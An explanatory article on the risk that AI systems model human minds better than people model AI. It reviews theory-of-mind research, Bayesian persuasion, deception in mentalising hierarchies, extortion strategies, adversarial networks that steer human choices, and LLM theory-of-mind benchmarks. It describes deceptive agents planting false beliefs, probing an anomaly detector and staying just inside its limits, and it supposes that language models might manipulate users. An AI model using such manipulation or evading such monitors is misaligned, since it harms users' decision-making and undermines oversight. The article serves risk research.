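# Risks if AI systems model human minds better than humans model AI

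## What does it mean for AI to understand people better than people understand AI?

An AI system and the person using it each form expectations about the other. A chatbot's reply depends partly on what the conversation has revealed about the user and what they want. The user has some idea of what the chatbot knows, how it will respond and whether its advice is good. The *modelling gap* is the difference between how well AI predicts people and how well people predict AI. AI safety researchers worry about a gap in AI's favour, because an AI that can predict people's reactions while remaining hard to predict could more easily steer them.

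A system understands people, in the sense used here, if it can reliably anticipate what they will do, such as what a customer will agree to. It does not need to have feelings or grasp meanings as a person does. Some ways of anticipating people are better than others, and psychologists have spent more than forty years distinguishing them in children and apes. Most of the vocabulary on this subject comes from that work.

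### Theory of mind and its orders

*Theory of mind* is the ability to explain and predict behaviour by attributing beliefs, desires and intentions. David Premack and Guy Woodruff coined the term in a 1978 paper about chimpanzees, and developmental psychologists soon devised a test for it in children. In the Sally-Anne task, a child watches a short play with two dolls, Sally and Anne. Sally puts a marble in her basket and leaves the room. While she is away, Anne moves the marble to a box. When Sally comes back, the experimenter asks the child where Sally will look for it.

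The right answer is the basket, because Sally did not see the marble being moved. The task is informative because her belief is false. If the marble had stayed put, a child could answer correctly by saying where it was, without considering what Sally believes. Children pass by about age four, according to Leslie (1994), a psychologist who helped design the task; younger children tend to choose the box.

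Theory of mind comes in *orders*, which count how many mental states are nested inside one another. Gross illustrates this with the dolls Sally and Anne in *Inferring mental states from animated faces in autism*. "Sally thinks the marble is in the basket" is first order, and "Anne thinks that Sally thinks the marble is in the basket" is second order. A third-order case would be Sally suspecting that Anne thinks that Sally believes the marble is in the basket. The higher orders matter for anyone trying to influence someone who may be on guard. A seller who considers the buyer's belief that the seller wants a quick deal is already working at second order. Formal models of strategic interaction use a closely related idea, *depth of mentalising*, which is the number of levels of "I think that you think" an agent can represent.

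*LLMs achieve adult human performance on higher-order theory of mind tasks* (Street, Siy and colleagues, 2024) counts the mental state of the person taking the test as the first order, so its numbers are one higher than those in developmental research. The five orders it says adults can generally manage are four in the Sally-Anne count.

In human-computer interaction research, a *mutual theory of mind* means that each side of a conversation models the other and revises its model based on the other's feedback (Yan, Varadarajan and colleagues, 2026, *Who Attributes a Mind to Whom?*). *Expedient Assistance and Consequential Misunderstanding* (2024), a set of invented scenarios about future assistants, adds two second-order models, the person's understanding of what the AI knows about them and the AI's model of how the person sees it. There can be a modelling gap at this level too. For example,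 someone may know a lot about how chatbots work in general but not know what a particular one has inferred about them.

### Cues, causes and plans

A child or a machine could pass the Sally-Anne task without considering anyone's beliefs, by relying on the rule that people look for things where they last saw them. *Large Language Models Persuade Without Planning Theory of Mind* (Moore, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) therefore separates three abilities that a correct answer may not distinguish. *Associative* theory of mind maps cues onto mental states or behaviour. *Causal* theory of mind represents how beliefs and desires produce actions. *Planning* theory of mind uses that causal model in an interaction to choose actions that will change what the other person believes, wants or does.

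The distinction comes from *Planning with Theory of Mind* (Ho, Saxe and Cushman, 2022), which explains it with an example about a food truck. Harold usually buys lunch from a Lebanese truck. He saw it in the north lot this morning, but it has since moved to the south lot. His friend Grace can predict that he will walk north either by reasoning about his belief and his appetite, or by having noticed over the months that he goes to wherever he last saw the truck.

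Now suppose Grace wants Harold to find the truck, and that Harold leaves by the south door only on days when the truck is in the south lot. His choice of door is then an excellent predictor of where he will eat, but urging him to take the south door won't change where he eats. He will walk out of it and turn north, because his belief about where the truck is has not changed. Grace needs to change that belief, for example by telling him to look out of the south window. If she also wants to keep the news from their colleague Luke, she can announce free t-shirts in the south lot, knowing that Harold wants a t-shirt and Luke does not. Probably no one has tried this before, so Grace could not get the idea from a record of past lunches. She can find the plan only by working out how a new belief would combine with each man's desires.

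Ho and his co-authors also describe a way of influencing people without modeling them. If Harold smiles whenever Grace uses a certain phrase, and she likes his smile, she may come to use the phrase more often without asking why it works. Psychologists call this a habit. The corresponding technique in machine learning, which reinforces actions that have earned reward before, has trained neural networks to do complex things. So an AI system could in principle become good at influencing people the same way, without understanding them. That would be worth worrying about too, but it would probably fail in different cases than understanding would, because habits work best in situations that resemble past ones.

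### User models

A *user model* is what an AI system represents or infers about the particular person it is dealing with, rather than about people in general. The term is older than chatbots. *User Modeling in Model-Driven Engineering* (2024) describes a user model in software engineering as a structured record of the preferences, goals, behaviour and demographic details that matter to an application. Some entries, like age, stay fixed during a session, while others, like mood, can change from minute to minute. A programmer decides which entries exist, and anyone with access can open the record and read it.

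A language model can learn to profile its users as a by-product of learning to converse, without anyone writing a record. In *Designing a Dashboard for Transparency and Control of Conversational AI*, Chen, Wu and colleagues (2024) found that they could read an open chatbot's estimates of a user's age, gender, education and socioeconomic status from its internal activity. Ordinary users never see these estimates and may not suspect that they exist, so the team built a display to show them.

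### Persuasion, manipulation and deception

Most writers on the subject see the harm as some form of unwelcome influence. *A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI* (El-Sayed, Akbulut and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes persuasion from two other kinds of influence, coercion and exploitation. Coercion works through incentives that a person cannot resist, such as a threat of violence. Exploitation, in the paper's narrow sense, takes unjust advantage of someone's circumstances. *Persuasion* shapes a belief or an action in a way that the person could, at least in theory, resist.

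Persuasion is rational when it offers relevant facts, sound reasons or other trustworthy evidence. It becomes *manipulation* when it exploits cognitive biases and mental shortcuts, or misrepresents information, in ways likely to degrade the person's decision-making. *Deception* is manipulation that plants false beliefs. Much manipulation involves no falsehood. For example, someone who plays on a friend's guilt to get a loan may say nothing untrue.

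In practice, rational persuasion and manipulation can occur together. El-Sayed and colleagues give the example of a fitness coach who cites good evidence for exercise and, in the same session, shames a client about their body. Acting on good reasons can also cause harm, as when someone serves a child a nutritious meal without knowing about the child's allergy. Most philosophical accounts consider manipulation wrong even when the outcome is harmless, because it fails to respect the person's capacity to decide.

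Philosophers usually define manipulation as intentional and covert, but the requirement of intent is hard to apply to a machine. The 2024 definition of manipulative AI output avoids this problem by considering only the output's likely effect on the reader. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026), which shares two authors with the 2024 work, puts the word "deliberately" back into the definition. It also describes persuasion more broadly, as any influence aimed at changing a person's beliefs or behaviour. This definition is simpler, and it is the one most experiments effectively measure.

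### Four claims in one worry

The worry about a modelling gap is easy to state in a sentence and hard to test in that form, because it bundles together four claims:

1. AI systems predict people well.
2. People predict AI systems badly.
3. The side with the better predictions can use the difference against the other.
4. Something gives the AI system, or whoever operates it, a reason to do so.

Any of these can be true without the others. A film service that always recommends more of whatever genre someone watched last may predict its customers' tastes very accurately, but its customers can predict its next recommendation just as accurately, so there is no gap. Conversely, people struggle to predict a chatbot that solves a hard problem and then botches an easy one, but its erratic behaviour gives the chatbot no power over them if it knows little about them.

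Even a wide gap in understanding is not necessarily exploitable. An AI system might forecast very accurately how someone will vote but contain no information about what would change the vote. The person may also have time to check a claim, or a friend to ask. Conversely, an AI system can influence people without having superior insight into them. Moore and colleagues conclude that a language model did this in their experiments, so successful persuasion does not by itself show that a system understands people.

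Whether an AI uses a better understanding of people to help or harm them depends partly on motive. A tutor that sees precisely why a pupil keeps getting fractions wrong has an advantage over the pupil and uses it to teach. *Towards a Theory of AI Personhood* (Ward, 2025) notes that better theory of mind in AI may support cooperation with people as well as deception and manipulation. A motive to misuse this understanding could come from the system itself, if training has left it with goals that conflict with its users' interests, or from the businesses behind it. *AI-powered Augmented Reality as a Threat Vector for Human Manipulation* (Rosenberg, 2026) describes a hypothetical case of the second kind, in which advertisers pay for a system that tries to influence someone, detects the reaction, adjusts and tries again. This is an argument about where commercial incentives lead rather than evidence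 that such systems exist, but it shows how an operator could supply a motive that the AI lacks.

Akbulut and colleagues measure two related things separately: *efficacy*, which is how often influence succeeds, and *propensity*, which is how often a model uses manipulative techniques. They found that propensity did not consistently predict efficacy. A model can be capable of influencing people but rarely use manipulative techniques, or use them constantly without success.

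The four claims are logically separate, but they could easily become true together. A company that profits from influencing its users has a reason to collect more data about them and to fund better predictions of their behavior, but less reason to help them predict its product.

### How the gap could open

The gap can widen if AI gets better at understanding people or if people get worse at understanding AI. In a hypothetical example, an AI system correctly predicts people's choices 70 per cent of the time, and people correctly predict the system's choices 60 per cent of the time. The gap doubles from 10 points to 20 if the system's accuracy rises to 80 per cent. It also doubles if the system learns nothing new about people but an update changes its behaviour and people's accuracy falls to 50 per cent. Limits on personal data might help in the first case but would not in the second, where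 people would need better explanations or a slower pace of change. Real gaps are harder to measure because predicting a person's vote and predicting a chatbot's mistakes are different tasks with no common scale.

There are decent reasons to expect AI to understand people better than people understand AI. Language models train on vast records of human behaviour, including arguments, confessions, negotiations and sales pitches. Most people have had only a few years with conversational AI, and the systems keep changing. *What should I say?* (2024) suggests that an AI agent may find it easier to form a theory of a human mind than the reverse, since an AI has no body language to read and even specialists struggle to trace how it reached an answer. Rosenberg adds that a simulated face or voice can display whatever emotion suits the purpose, while the user's expressions remain informative.

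Asking the system to explain itself is an obvious remedy, but Chen and colleagues warn that language models often give convincing and spurious accounts of their own output. Participants in the study behind *AI and My Values* (2026) could read a chatbot's reasoning and still could not tell whether it served their interests or some hidden aim. (The researchers had not given it one.)

People also tend to understand AI by analogy with other people, as *When Researchers Say Mental Model/Theory of Mind of AI* (2025) observes, while the AI builds statistical models of what people do. The analogy is misleading but not useless. *The AI Side of the Human-AI Companion Relationship* (Fabes, Martin and colleagues, 2026) argues that users of companion chatbots are right to notice that the chatbot responds and adapts to them, but misunderstand how it does so. They infer a lasting partner whom the relationship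 has changed, when no such self persists between prompts.

None of this makes the gap inevitable. Records of what people did are good for learning associations but may be worse for learning what would have changed their minds, although written arguments and the replies to them contain some of that information. People can also study AI in ways they can't study each other. A developer can run the same model a thousand times on slightly different questions, or search inside it for its representation of the user, as Chen's team did. But the people with that access are mostly those who build the systems, and users usually have only the conversation to go on.

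## How does knowing more about the other side let one party exploit it?

A persuader can gain an advantage just by choosing what the listener learns, even if everything the listener hears is true and the listener knows what the persuader is trying to do. *Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011) demonstrates this with a prosecutor and a judge, neither of whom understands the other better. The example therefore shows how much influence is possible without a gap in understanding.

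### Persuading a rational judge

In the example, 30 per cent of defendants are guilty, and both the prosecutor and the judge know it. The judge wants to reach the right verdict, so she convicts if the evidence makes guilt at least 50 per cent likely. The prosecutor wants a conviction whether or not the defendant is guilty. He chooses how to investigate, including which forensic tests to order and whom to subpoena, but the law requires him to report the full result.

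Without an investigation, the judge acquits everyone, since any given defendant is probably innocent. A perfectly accurate investigation would lead her to convict the guilty 30 per cent. The prosecutor can do better with one that always incriminates the guilty but also incriminates three in seven of the innocent. For 100 defendants, the results look like this:

| | Incriminated | Cleared | Total |
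|---|---|---|---|
| Guilty | 30 | 0 | 30 |
| Innocent | 30 | 40 | 70 |
| Total | 60 | 40 | 100 |

Half of the 60 incriminated defendants are guilty, which is just enough for the judge to convict them all. She therefore convicts 60 per cent of defendants, even though she knows that only 30 per cent are guilty and that the prosecutor designed the investigation to maximise convictions.

The judge reasons correctly. Bayes' rule, the rule for updating beliefs on evidence, requires her beliefs after the investigation to average out to her belief before it, and they do, since 0.6 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.3. But the prosecutor can choose how her beliefs are spread around that average. He raises her belief in guilt exactly to her threshold for convicting in 60 cases. To do this, he has to let her become certain that the other 40 defendants are innocent, but that doesn't hurt his conviction rate because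 she would have acquitted them anyway.

She reaches the right verdict in 70 cases out of 100, the same number as if she had acquitted everyone without an investigation. So the evidence has left her no better or worse off, but 30 innocent people have been convicted. Kamenica and Gentzkow suggest that if persuasion systematically harms the people it targets, those people may not be fully rational.

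Although the judge and the prosecutor are equally well informed about the case, the prosecutor needs to know a lot about the judge. Suppose she actually requires 60 per cent certainty. An investigation designed for a threshold of 50 per cent would then produce no convictions, since no defendant would look more than 50 per cent likely to be guilty. A prosecutor who knew her real threshold could incriminate fewer innocent people and still convict half of all defendants. He also needs to know her initial beliefs. *Data-Driven Persuasion* (2025) drops that assumption and studies an inexperienced prosecutor who does not know how common guilt is, while the judge does.

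The result also assumes that the prosecutor cannot distort or hide what he finds. This fits a car dealer offering a test drive, since the customer sees directly how the car drives. It fits a chatbot less well, since the user often cannot check what it left out.

### When one side can think a level deeper

*Mitigating Deception in a Cognitive Hierarchy with Off-Policy Counterfactual Anomaly Detection* (Alon, Barnby and colleagues, 2024) studies a victim who, unlike the judge, can't work out everything the other side is doing. The agents are simulated and differ in their depth of mentalising (how deeply they model other minds), which starts at −1. An agent at depth −1 reacts to events without modelling anyone. An agent at depth 0 assumes that others are at depth −1 and tries to infer what they want. An agent at depth 1 assumes that others are at depth 0, so it also keeps track of what they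 believe.

The mathematics comes from *interactive partially observable Markov decision processes* (I-POMDPs), a framework that Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi introduced in 2005. In the ordinary, non-interactive version, an agent cannot see the full state of its surroundings. It assigns probabilities to the possible states, updates them as it observes more, and picks the action with the best expected long-run reward. The interactive version adds the preferences and beliefs of other agents to the list of things it is unsure about. Leaving aside uncertainty about the surroundings, the update is

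$$b_t(\theta) \propto P(a_t \mid \theta, h_{t-1})\; b_{t-1}(\theta)$$

Here θ is a type of opponent, *a* is the opponent's latest action, *h* is the history of play before it, and *b* is the probability the agent assigns to that type. After each action, the agent shifts probability toward the types that were more likely to take that action. At depth 0, a type is only a set of preferences. At depth 1, a type also includes the opponent's current beliefs, which the agent tracks by simulating the opponent's update within its own.

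The formula only moves probability between types already on the shallower agent's list. A type that isn't on the list starts with no probability and never gains any, whatever the opponent does. The agent can't easily add the deeper opponent to the list, because that opponent contains a working model of the agent, including the list itself. To represent the opponent, the agent would need a model of itself and its own list, which would have to contain the deeper opponent again, and so on without end. The framework avoids this regress by allowing each agent to model only agents shallower than itself.

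### The twelve-round ultimatum game

Alon and his co-authors illustrate the consequences with a repeated ultimatum game. In each of twelve rounds, a sender receives one unit of money and offers the receiver a share of it, in steps of a tenth. If the receiver accepts, they split the money as proposed; otherwise, neither gets anything.

The receiver is at depth 0 and considers only a few types of sender. One makes offers at random. The others want to keep as much as possible, above a minimum share of either 10 or 50 per cent. These self-interested senders open with an offer close to zero and raise it when the receiver refuses, so the receiver's best policy is to keep refusing until the offers stop improving. Refusing a random sender achieves nothing, because its next offer will also be random, so the receiver should accept whatever that sender offers.

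A sender at depth 1 can simulate all of this reasoning, and it finds a way to exploit it:

1. It opens with a fairly generous offer. A self-interested sender of the kind the receiver knows about would almost never do that, so the receiver concludes that it is probably dealing with a random sender.
2. It then cuts its offers sharply. A random sender is as likely to produce one sequence of offers as any other, so a run of low offers never rules that type out.
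3. The receiver goes on accepting, because it still believes that refusing would be pointless.

The sender gives up some money in the first round to create a false belief and makes it back over the rest of the game. On average, it keeps 40 to 70 per cent more than the receiver expects, depending on its minimum share, and the receiver never changes its behaviour.

Whether a player's depth of reasoning is an advantage depends on the opponent. In another of the paper's games, two players choose a row and a column from a table of payoffs, and only the row player may know which of two tables applies. A row player at depth 1 misleads a column player at depth 0 by acting as if the other table applied, and finishes seven points ahead on average. A column player at depth 2 recognizes the bluff and exploits it. The row player can't conceive of being out-bluffed, so it attributes the surprising moves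 to noise.

### Noticing that something is wrong

A receiver that can't understand the deception may still notice that its opponent doesn't behave like anyone it knows. Alon and colleagues propose that the receiver run two checks after each round. First, it checks whether the offers look typical of any type of opponent on its list. It does this by compressing the record of offers with gzip, an ordinary file-compression program, and comparing the result with simulated records. Repetitive offers compress too well to be random. Second, it checks whether its total earnings are in the range it would expect against that type.

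If no type passes both checks, the receiver stops trying to work out what the sender wants and refuses every later offer. Under this *grim trigger* policy, the receiver loses its own share too. But a sender that reasons deeply enough to simulate the receiver can predict the refusal, so it has a reason to behave better.

With the defence in place, the deceptive sender still pretended to be random, but it had to vary its offers and give up more to maintain the pretence. At the settings the paper illustrates, the ratio of the sender's earnings to the receiver's fell by more than 40 per cent. This made the division fairer, but at some settings the receiver earned less than half of what it earned without the defence.

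When its checks were strict, the defence also sometimes flagged senders that really were random, and the receiver then turned down money for no reason. As the paper describes it, the check on earnings is triggered even when the receiver earns more than expected. Deceptive senders with a low minimum share used simulation to find the limits of the checks and stayed just inside them for as long as this was profitable. The paper compares this to Goodhart's law, the tendency of a measure to stop working once people act on it. No single setting worked best against all the senders, so someone using such a defence would need to know roughly what kind of opponent to expect, which the victim doesn't know.

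### Extortion without insight

Press and Dyson (2012), in *Iterated Prisoner’s Dilemma contains strategies that dominate any evolutionary opponent*, found a form of exploitation that doesn't require the detailed model of the victim that the sender needed in the ultimatum game. In the prisoner's dilemma, two players each choose to cooperate or defect. If both cooperate, they get 3 points each, and if both defect, they get 1 each. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the cooperator gets 0. Before this paper, it had seemed that neither player could force an unfair split on the other when the same two played repeatedly.

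Press and Dyson showed that one player can do so with a fixed rule that looks back only one round. They called such rules *zero-determinant strategies*, because they work by making a certain determinant in the equations for the average scores equal zero. This forces a straight-line relation between the two scores. An extortionate rule with a factor of 3, for example, enforces

$$s_X - 1 = 3\,(s_Y - 1)$$

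where *X* is the extortioner and *Y* the victim. Whatever the victim gains above the 1 point for mutual defection, the extortioner gains three times as much. The rule that does this cooperates 11 times in 13 after both players cooperated, half the time after the victim alone defected, 7 times in 26 after the extortioner alone defected, and never after both defected. The victim's best response is to cooperate every time, which gives the extortioner about 3.73 points a round and the victim 1.91. The victim does better than under constant defection but worse than the 3 points that fair cooperation would bring. Remembering more of the past doesn't help.

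A victim who adjusts its play only to raise its own score therefore tends towards full cooperation, and always reached it in Press and Dyson's simulations. A victim with a theory of mind can notice that the extortioner might change her strategy and refuse to cooperate until she does, which turns the game into an ultimatum game. But refusing only works if the extortioner is watching. If she has set her strategy and "gone to lunch", as the paper puts it, refusing lowers both players' scores without changing her strategy. Her advantage comes from knowing the mathematics of the game and committing to a rule, and she could use the same rule on anyone.

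Real people proved harder to exploit. Hilbe, Röhl and Milinski (2014), in *Extortion subdues human players but is finally punished in the prisoner’s dilemma*, had 60 students play 60 rounds against a computer program without telling them what kind of opponent they had. Some faced an extortionate strategy and others a generous one, which rewarded cooperation just as well but was not designed to come out ahead. The extortionate programs outscored the people they played, but people cooperated with them only 34.2 per cent of the time, against 67.7 per cent with the generous programs, and the generous programs earned over 18 per cent more. In the last ten rounds, a third of the people facing extortion refused to cooperate at all, giving up money to avoid an unfair result. More than half of all participants later reported that fairness had affected their decisions.

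Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2016), in *Extortion can outperform generosity in the iterated prisoner's dilemma*, got the opposite, less reassuring result by changing two conditions. They told some of their 256 participants that the opponent was a computer, and they had some play 500 rounds instead of 60. When participants knew about the computer and played the long game, the extortionate program earned 2.94 points a round and the generous one 2.26. Neither change was enough by itself. People's cooperation with the extortionate program rose from 56 per cent in the first hundred rounds to 76 per cent in the last hundred. Wang and colleagues suggest that people may demand less fairness from a machine and, given time, settle for what earns them more. A student playing for small sums in a laboratory has less reason to object than someone whose savings are at stake. Still, many people use AI over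 long periods and know that it is a machine.

### Adversaries trained on human choices

None of these strategies was learned from data about people. In *Adversarial vulnerabilities of human decision-making*, Dezfouli, Nock and Dayan (2020) developed some that were. For each of three tasks, they trained a small neural network to predict people's choices from records of others doing the task. They then trained a second network, the adversary, to steer the first one. The adversary could be trained over many thousands of attempts, which would have been impractical with people. Finally, they tested the adversaries on new participants.

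In the first task, people repeatedly chose between two squares and saw a smiley face if their choice earned a reward. The adversary tried to make them prefer one square, but it had to assign exactly 25 rewards to each. The 157 participants chose the target square 70 per cent of the time, although equal rewards might suggest 50 per cent. The adversary began by rewarding the target consistently. Once people had settled on it, the adversary assigned the other square's rewards to rounds when they were unlikely to choose that square, so they never saw most of those rewards.

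Dezfouli and colleagues also trained an adversary against Q-learning, a simple learning algorithm. When used on the network that imitated people, it got the target chosen 58.1 per cent of the time, compared with 76.4 per cent for the adversary trained on human data. This is probably the clearest evidence in these studies that a better model of the victim makes exploitation more effective.

In the second task, people pressed a key for common "go" symbols and held back for rare "no-go" symbols, which made up a tenth of the 350 trials. The adversary could only change the order of the symbols, and it had no information about the person it was facing, so it relied on what it had learned about people in general. The 139 participants made an average of 11.7 errors, compared with 9.5 for people who saw the symbols in random order. The adversary put more of the no-go symbols towards the end, when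 people tend to make mistakes, but spread them out enough to keep people from becoming alert.

In the third task, a trust game, a person received 20 units in each of ten rounds and could invest any of them with the adversary. The experimenters tripled the investment, and the adversary decided how much to repay. One adversary, trained to maximise its own earnings, began with high repayments and then cut them sharply, repaying nothing in the last round. It earned significantly more from its 209 human partners than a trustee that repaid at random. Its strategy resembles that of the deceptive sender in the ultimatum game, but the adversary learned from human behaviour rather than from an assumed theory of how its victim reasons.

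The team also trained an adversary to equalise earnings, and it narrowed the gap among 155 other participants. It too built trust with high early repayments.

The stand-in network predicted choices from earlier choices and rewards. Nobody designed it to represent beliefs or desires, so these adversaries could plan ahead without anything that clearly counts as theory of mind. They also worked under easier conditions than a real manipulator would. They controlled the participants' rewards or what the participants saw, the tasks were very simple, and the participants had only cents at stake and presumably little reason to be suspicious.

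### Do these results apply to AI systems and people?

The strict result about depth probably doesn't describe people's situation with AI. The simulated receiver couldn't consider that the sender might be cleverer, but a person who can't follow a confidence trick can still suspect one, and can decide to reason more carefully when the stakes are high. Alon and colleagues think language models with a high level of theory of mind might well manipulate users if doing so benefited the models, and suggest that a version of their alarm could monitor what the models write. They did not test this on a language model.

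An AI system's advantage is more likely to come from better information than from reasoning through more levels of "I think that you think." Suppose a sales chatbot has records of a million negotiations that show the price at which similar customers usually walk away. The customer may understand what the chatbot is doing and why, but they don't know the lowest price it would accept, and more levels of reasoning wouldn't tell them. The chatbot, meanwhile, can estimate the most they will pay. The prosecutor and the adversaries trained on human choices show how far this kind of advantage can go without deeper reasoning, though whether language models use such knowledge when they persuade real listeners has to be tested.

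People also have options that the formal games leave out or restrict. They can refuse a bad deal, as many of the students facing extortion did. But a refusal deters only if it hurts the other side and the other side responds. In the ultimatum game, the sender loses its whole share whenever the receiver refuses. A company with a hundred million users loses very little when one of them stops cooperating, and refusals can't change the behavior of a system that doesn't adapt to them. Customers acting together, or a regulator acting for them, could make a more credible threat.

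Asking someone else is often more useful. Kamenica and Gentzkow note that the judge in the courtroom example is exactly undecided when she sees an incriminating result, so even a little more evidence would help her. A prosecutor who expects her to look further has to design the investigation with that in mind. Similarly, a chatbot's user could check a recommendation with a friend or a competing service. Asking a second chatbot built on the same model might add very little.

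People can also leave a partner who exploits them. *Asymmetric Power Boosts Extortion in an Economic Experiment* describes models in which cooperation thrives because players choose their partners and avoid those who defect. *Human players manage to extort more than the mutual cooperation payoff* (D'Arcangelo, Andreozzi and Faillo, 2021) found that people do try to take the larger share in repeated games, but succeed only where extortion is part of a Nash equilibrium, meaning that neither side could do better by changing its strategy alone. In other games, the attempt destroyed cooperation. *Evolutionary instability of Zero Determinant strategies demonstrates that winning isn't everything* (2012) argues that players who gain an advantage by recognising their opponents will lose it as the opponents evolve to counteract it.

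All of these protections work better when people can see that something is wrong. An investor in the trust game could see the repayments shrinking and invest less. The people choosing between squares saw only the result of their own choice, so they could not know that the other square had just as many rewards, or that the adversary had placed those rewards where they would rarely look.

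## How well do AI systems reason about human minds in tests?

The adversaries trained on human choices could exploit people only in the simple tasks they had practised. A chatbot talks with many people about many subjects, so to exploit them it would need a much more general grasp of what people believe and want. Researchers usually test for this by giving a language model a short story and asking what one of the characters thinks. The best models now match or beat ordinary adults on several tests, including one that requires them to get others to believe something, not just recognise what others believe. But a high score can come from familiarity with the test, and a model that relies on familiar patterns may misjudge a real person in an unusual situation.

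### False-belief stories and small changes to them

For a study published in 2024, Michal Kosinski used forty new false-belief tasks, since models might have memorised the published ones. An assistant who did not know the study's hypothesis wrote them. GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model in 2023, solved about as many as six-year-olds do, according to the review *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026). Strachan and colleagues (2024) gave GPT-4 a broader set of tests from earlier psychological research. It did as well as people at understanding false beliefs and better at understanding irony.

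Tomer Ullman found in 2023 that small changes to such stories could make a model fail. In one standard story, someone finds a bag of popcorn labeled "chocolate" and wrongly believes it contains chocolate. Ullman made the bag transparent, so the person could see the popcorn. GPT-3.5, an older model than GPT-4, answered correctly on the original story but still attributed the false belief to the person in the changed version.

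The likely reason is *contamination*, meaning that a test, or something very like it, was in the model's training data. Language models were probably trained on many versions of the Sally-Anne task along with the right answers, unlike the children psychologists designed it for.

Newer models do better on altered stories. *Reasoning models* work through a problem in writing before they answer. *Reasoning Promotes Robustness in Theory of Mind Tasks* (de Haan, van der Putten and van Duijn, January 2026) reports scores for four of them on fourteen altered stories. The team wrote new stories because the models might have trained on Ullman's. Claude scored 10 out of 14 with its reasoning turned on and 7 with it off. GPT-5, DeepSeek R1 and Grok-3-mini scored between 9 and 9.5.

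In one story, Jake puts toys in a shoe box and writes "Nike shoes" on it himself. Without reasoning, Claude answered that Jake believed the box held Nike shoes, but it changed its answer when the researchers asked why. De Haan and colleagues think this suggests that reasoning helps models more reliably find answers already within their reach, rather than giving them a new ability.

Almost every model still failed on two kinds of alteration. One was Ullman's transparent container, where only GPT-5 earned at least half marks. In the other, an object was in plain view on top of something instead of inside it. In one of these stories, Adu leaves a flower on a chest and goes to school, and Lin moves it onto a suitcase while he is out. Adu should see the flower as soon as he comes back, but Claude answered that he would look on the chest, and its reasoning summary described the story as "a classic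 false belief task".

The researchers suspect that models fail here because they cannot picture the scene. It seems at least as likely that Claude recognised the story and gave the usual answer. The study used only two stories for each alteration, which is too few to distinguish these explanations.

Results the team collected from earlier work point to a similar problem. On one benchmark, OpenAI's reasoning model o1-preview answered every false-belief question correctly but only 36 per cent of the questions about characters whose beliefs were true. GPT-4o, which is not a reasoning model, got 38.5 per cent of the false-belief questions and 80.5 per cent of the others. A model that treated every story as containing a false belief would do well on the false-belief questions and badly on the others. However, some of o1-preview's errors may be mistakes in the answer key. *Beyond Belief Nesting*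 (You, Wang and colleagues, 2026) works out the answers to the test on which this benchmark was based, and disagrees with the key on almost a third of the questions that supposedly needed no theory of mind.

### Beliefs about beliefs

Street and colleagues tested whether models could follow more deeply nested thoughts. They wrote seven stories of about 200 words, each with three to five characters, on subjects such as rivalry at work and marital infidelity. Each story came with ten true-or-false statements about what the characters thought, from second to sixth order, and ten about facts in the story. The factual statements were equally long, so the researchers could tell whether wrong answers came from difficulty reasoning about minds or difficulty with long sentences.

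For comparison, adults in the UK whose first language was English gave 29,259 responses. Each person judged a single statement, so nobody could improve with practice. The team queried five models between February 2023 and January 2024: Google's LaMDA, PaLM and Flan-PaLM, and OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. On the statements about minds, people scored 90 per cent overall, GPT-4 89 per cent and Flan-PaLM 84 per cent. GPT-3.5 did little better than guessing, and LaMDA answered "true" to every statement.

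The evidence for the claim that GPT-4 exceeded adults is thin. The claim is based on the results at sixth order (fifth in the Sally-Anne count), where GPT-4 scored 93 per cent and people 82 per cent. Each score comes from 56 answers, so the difference is six answers, and it was not significant in the direct statistical comparison. At fifth order, people did significantly better, scoring 98 per cent to GPT-4's 82.

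The human score that GPT-4 was compared with is also probably higher than a typical adult's. For each statement, the team took the answer most people gave and marked it right or wrong, and a majority is usually right more often than its individual members.

A more basic problem is that a question can contain several nested beliefs without requiring anyone to keep track of them. Suppose the question is where Amy thinks Ben thinks Carol thinks Dan thinks the cake is. If all four watched together as someone put it in the fridge, the answer is the fridge. To account for this, You and colleagues define a question's *effective order* as the number of different events that settle its successive layers of belief. By this measure, no statement in the test by Street and colleagues required more than three events, so none classed above third order had a separate event for every layer. (A language model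 did the labelling for this check, so individual judgements may be wrong.) For many of the true statements at the deeper levels, the story had stated the nested belief outright.

The same team then wrote a test in which every layer depends on a different event, and in October 2026 reported scores for recent models. When the models answered immediately, GPT-6 Sol's accuracy fell from 92 per cent at first order to 32.5 per cent at fourth, counting orders as in the Sally-Anne task, and Claude Opus 5.5's fell from 69.5 to 16 per cent. With reasoning turned on, the four leading models averaged 60.5 per cent at fourth order.

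People found the questions even harder. In a small pilot, they got 6.7 per cent of the fourth-order questions right, against 41.7 per cent of similar questions that allowed a shortcut. Comparing them with the models is unfair, because the models could reread the stories and people could not. But if people do this badly without shortcuts, they probably don't rely on very deep nesting in everyday life, and an AI system capable of it might gain little.

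The models' errors were also easy to reduce. The model only had to turn the story into a list of who saw what and who knew about it, and an ordinary computer program then worked out the nested beliefs from the list. With reasoning turned on, this method raised average accuracy at fourth order to 83 per cent. An AI agent that writes and runs its own programs could do the same, so a model's score alone may understate what a system built on it can do.

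### Correct answers without a theory

Someone with a theory of mind can use the same knowledge of beliefs and desires to predict an action or to explain it afterwards, and can do so in different settings, such as a kitchen or a cinema. In November 2024, Muchovej, Royka and colleagues tested whether GPT-4o had this kind of knowledge (*GPT-4o Lacks Core Features of Theory of Mind*, 2026).

In the first task, Jason stands beside a closed box, and a covered basket is about 50 steps away. Each contains apples, oranges or both. Jason likes at least one of the fruits and has beliefs, which may be wrong, about what each container holds. GPT-4o predicted which container he would open for all 243 combinations of beliefs, preferences and actual contents. Its predictions agreed better with a set of rules that took into account Jason's beliefs, his preferences and the effort of walking than with versions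 that left one of these out. The researchers call this *coherence*. The task was easy, though, because the rules favoured the nearby box 85 per cent of the time.

They then moved the same problem to a film festival, where one film starts in 5 minutes and another in 90, and each lasts two hours. The earlier film replaces the box, the later one replaces the basket, and action and romance replace apples and oranges. If GPT-4o's understanding was abstract, its predictions should have carried over. But corresponding predictions in the two settings had a correlation of only 0.48, where 1 is perfect agreement. The correlation was 0.78 when GPT-4o had to infer what a character believed from what he did, and 0.18 when it had to infer what he wanted.

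The last check was for *consistency*. If a model sees Jason walk to the basket and infers that he likes oranges, then it should also predict that he will walk to the basket when it is told that he likes oranges and everything else is the same. GPT-4o did not do this reliably, even within a single setting. A manipulator with this weakness might explain convincingly why someone refused an offer, then make a new offer that should fail if its explanation is right.

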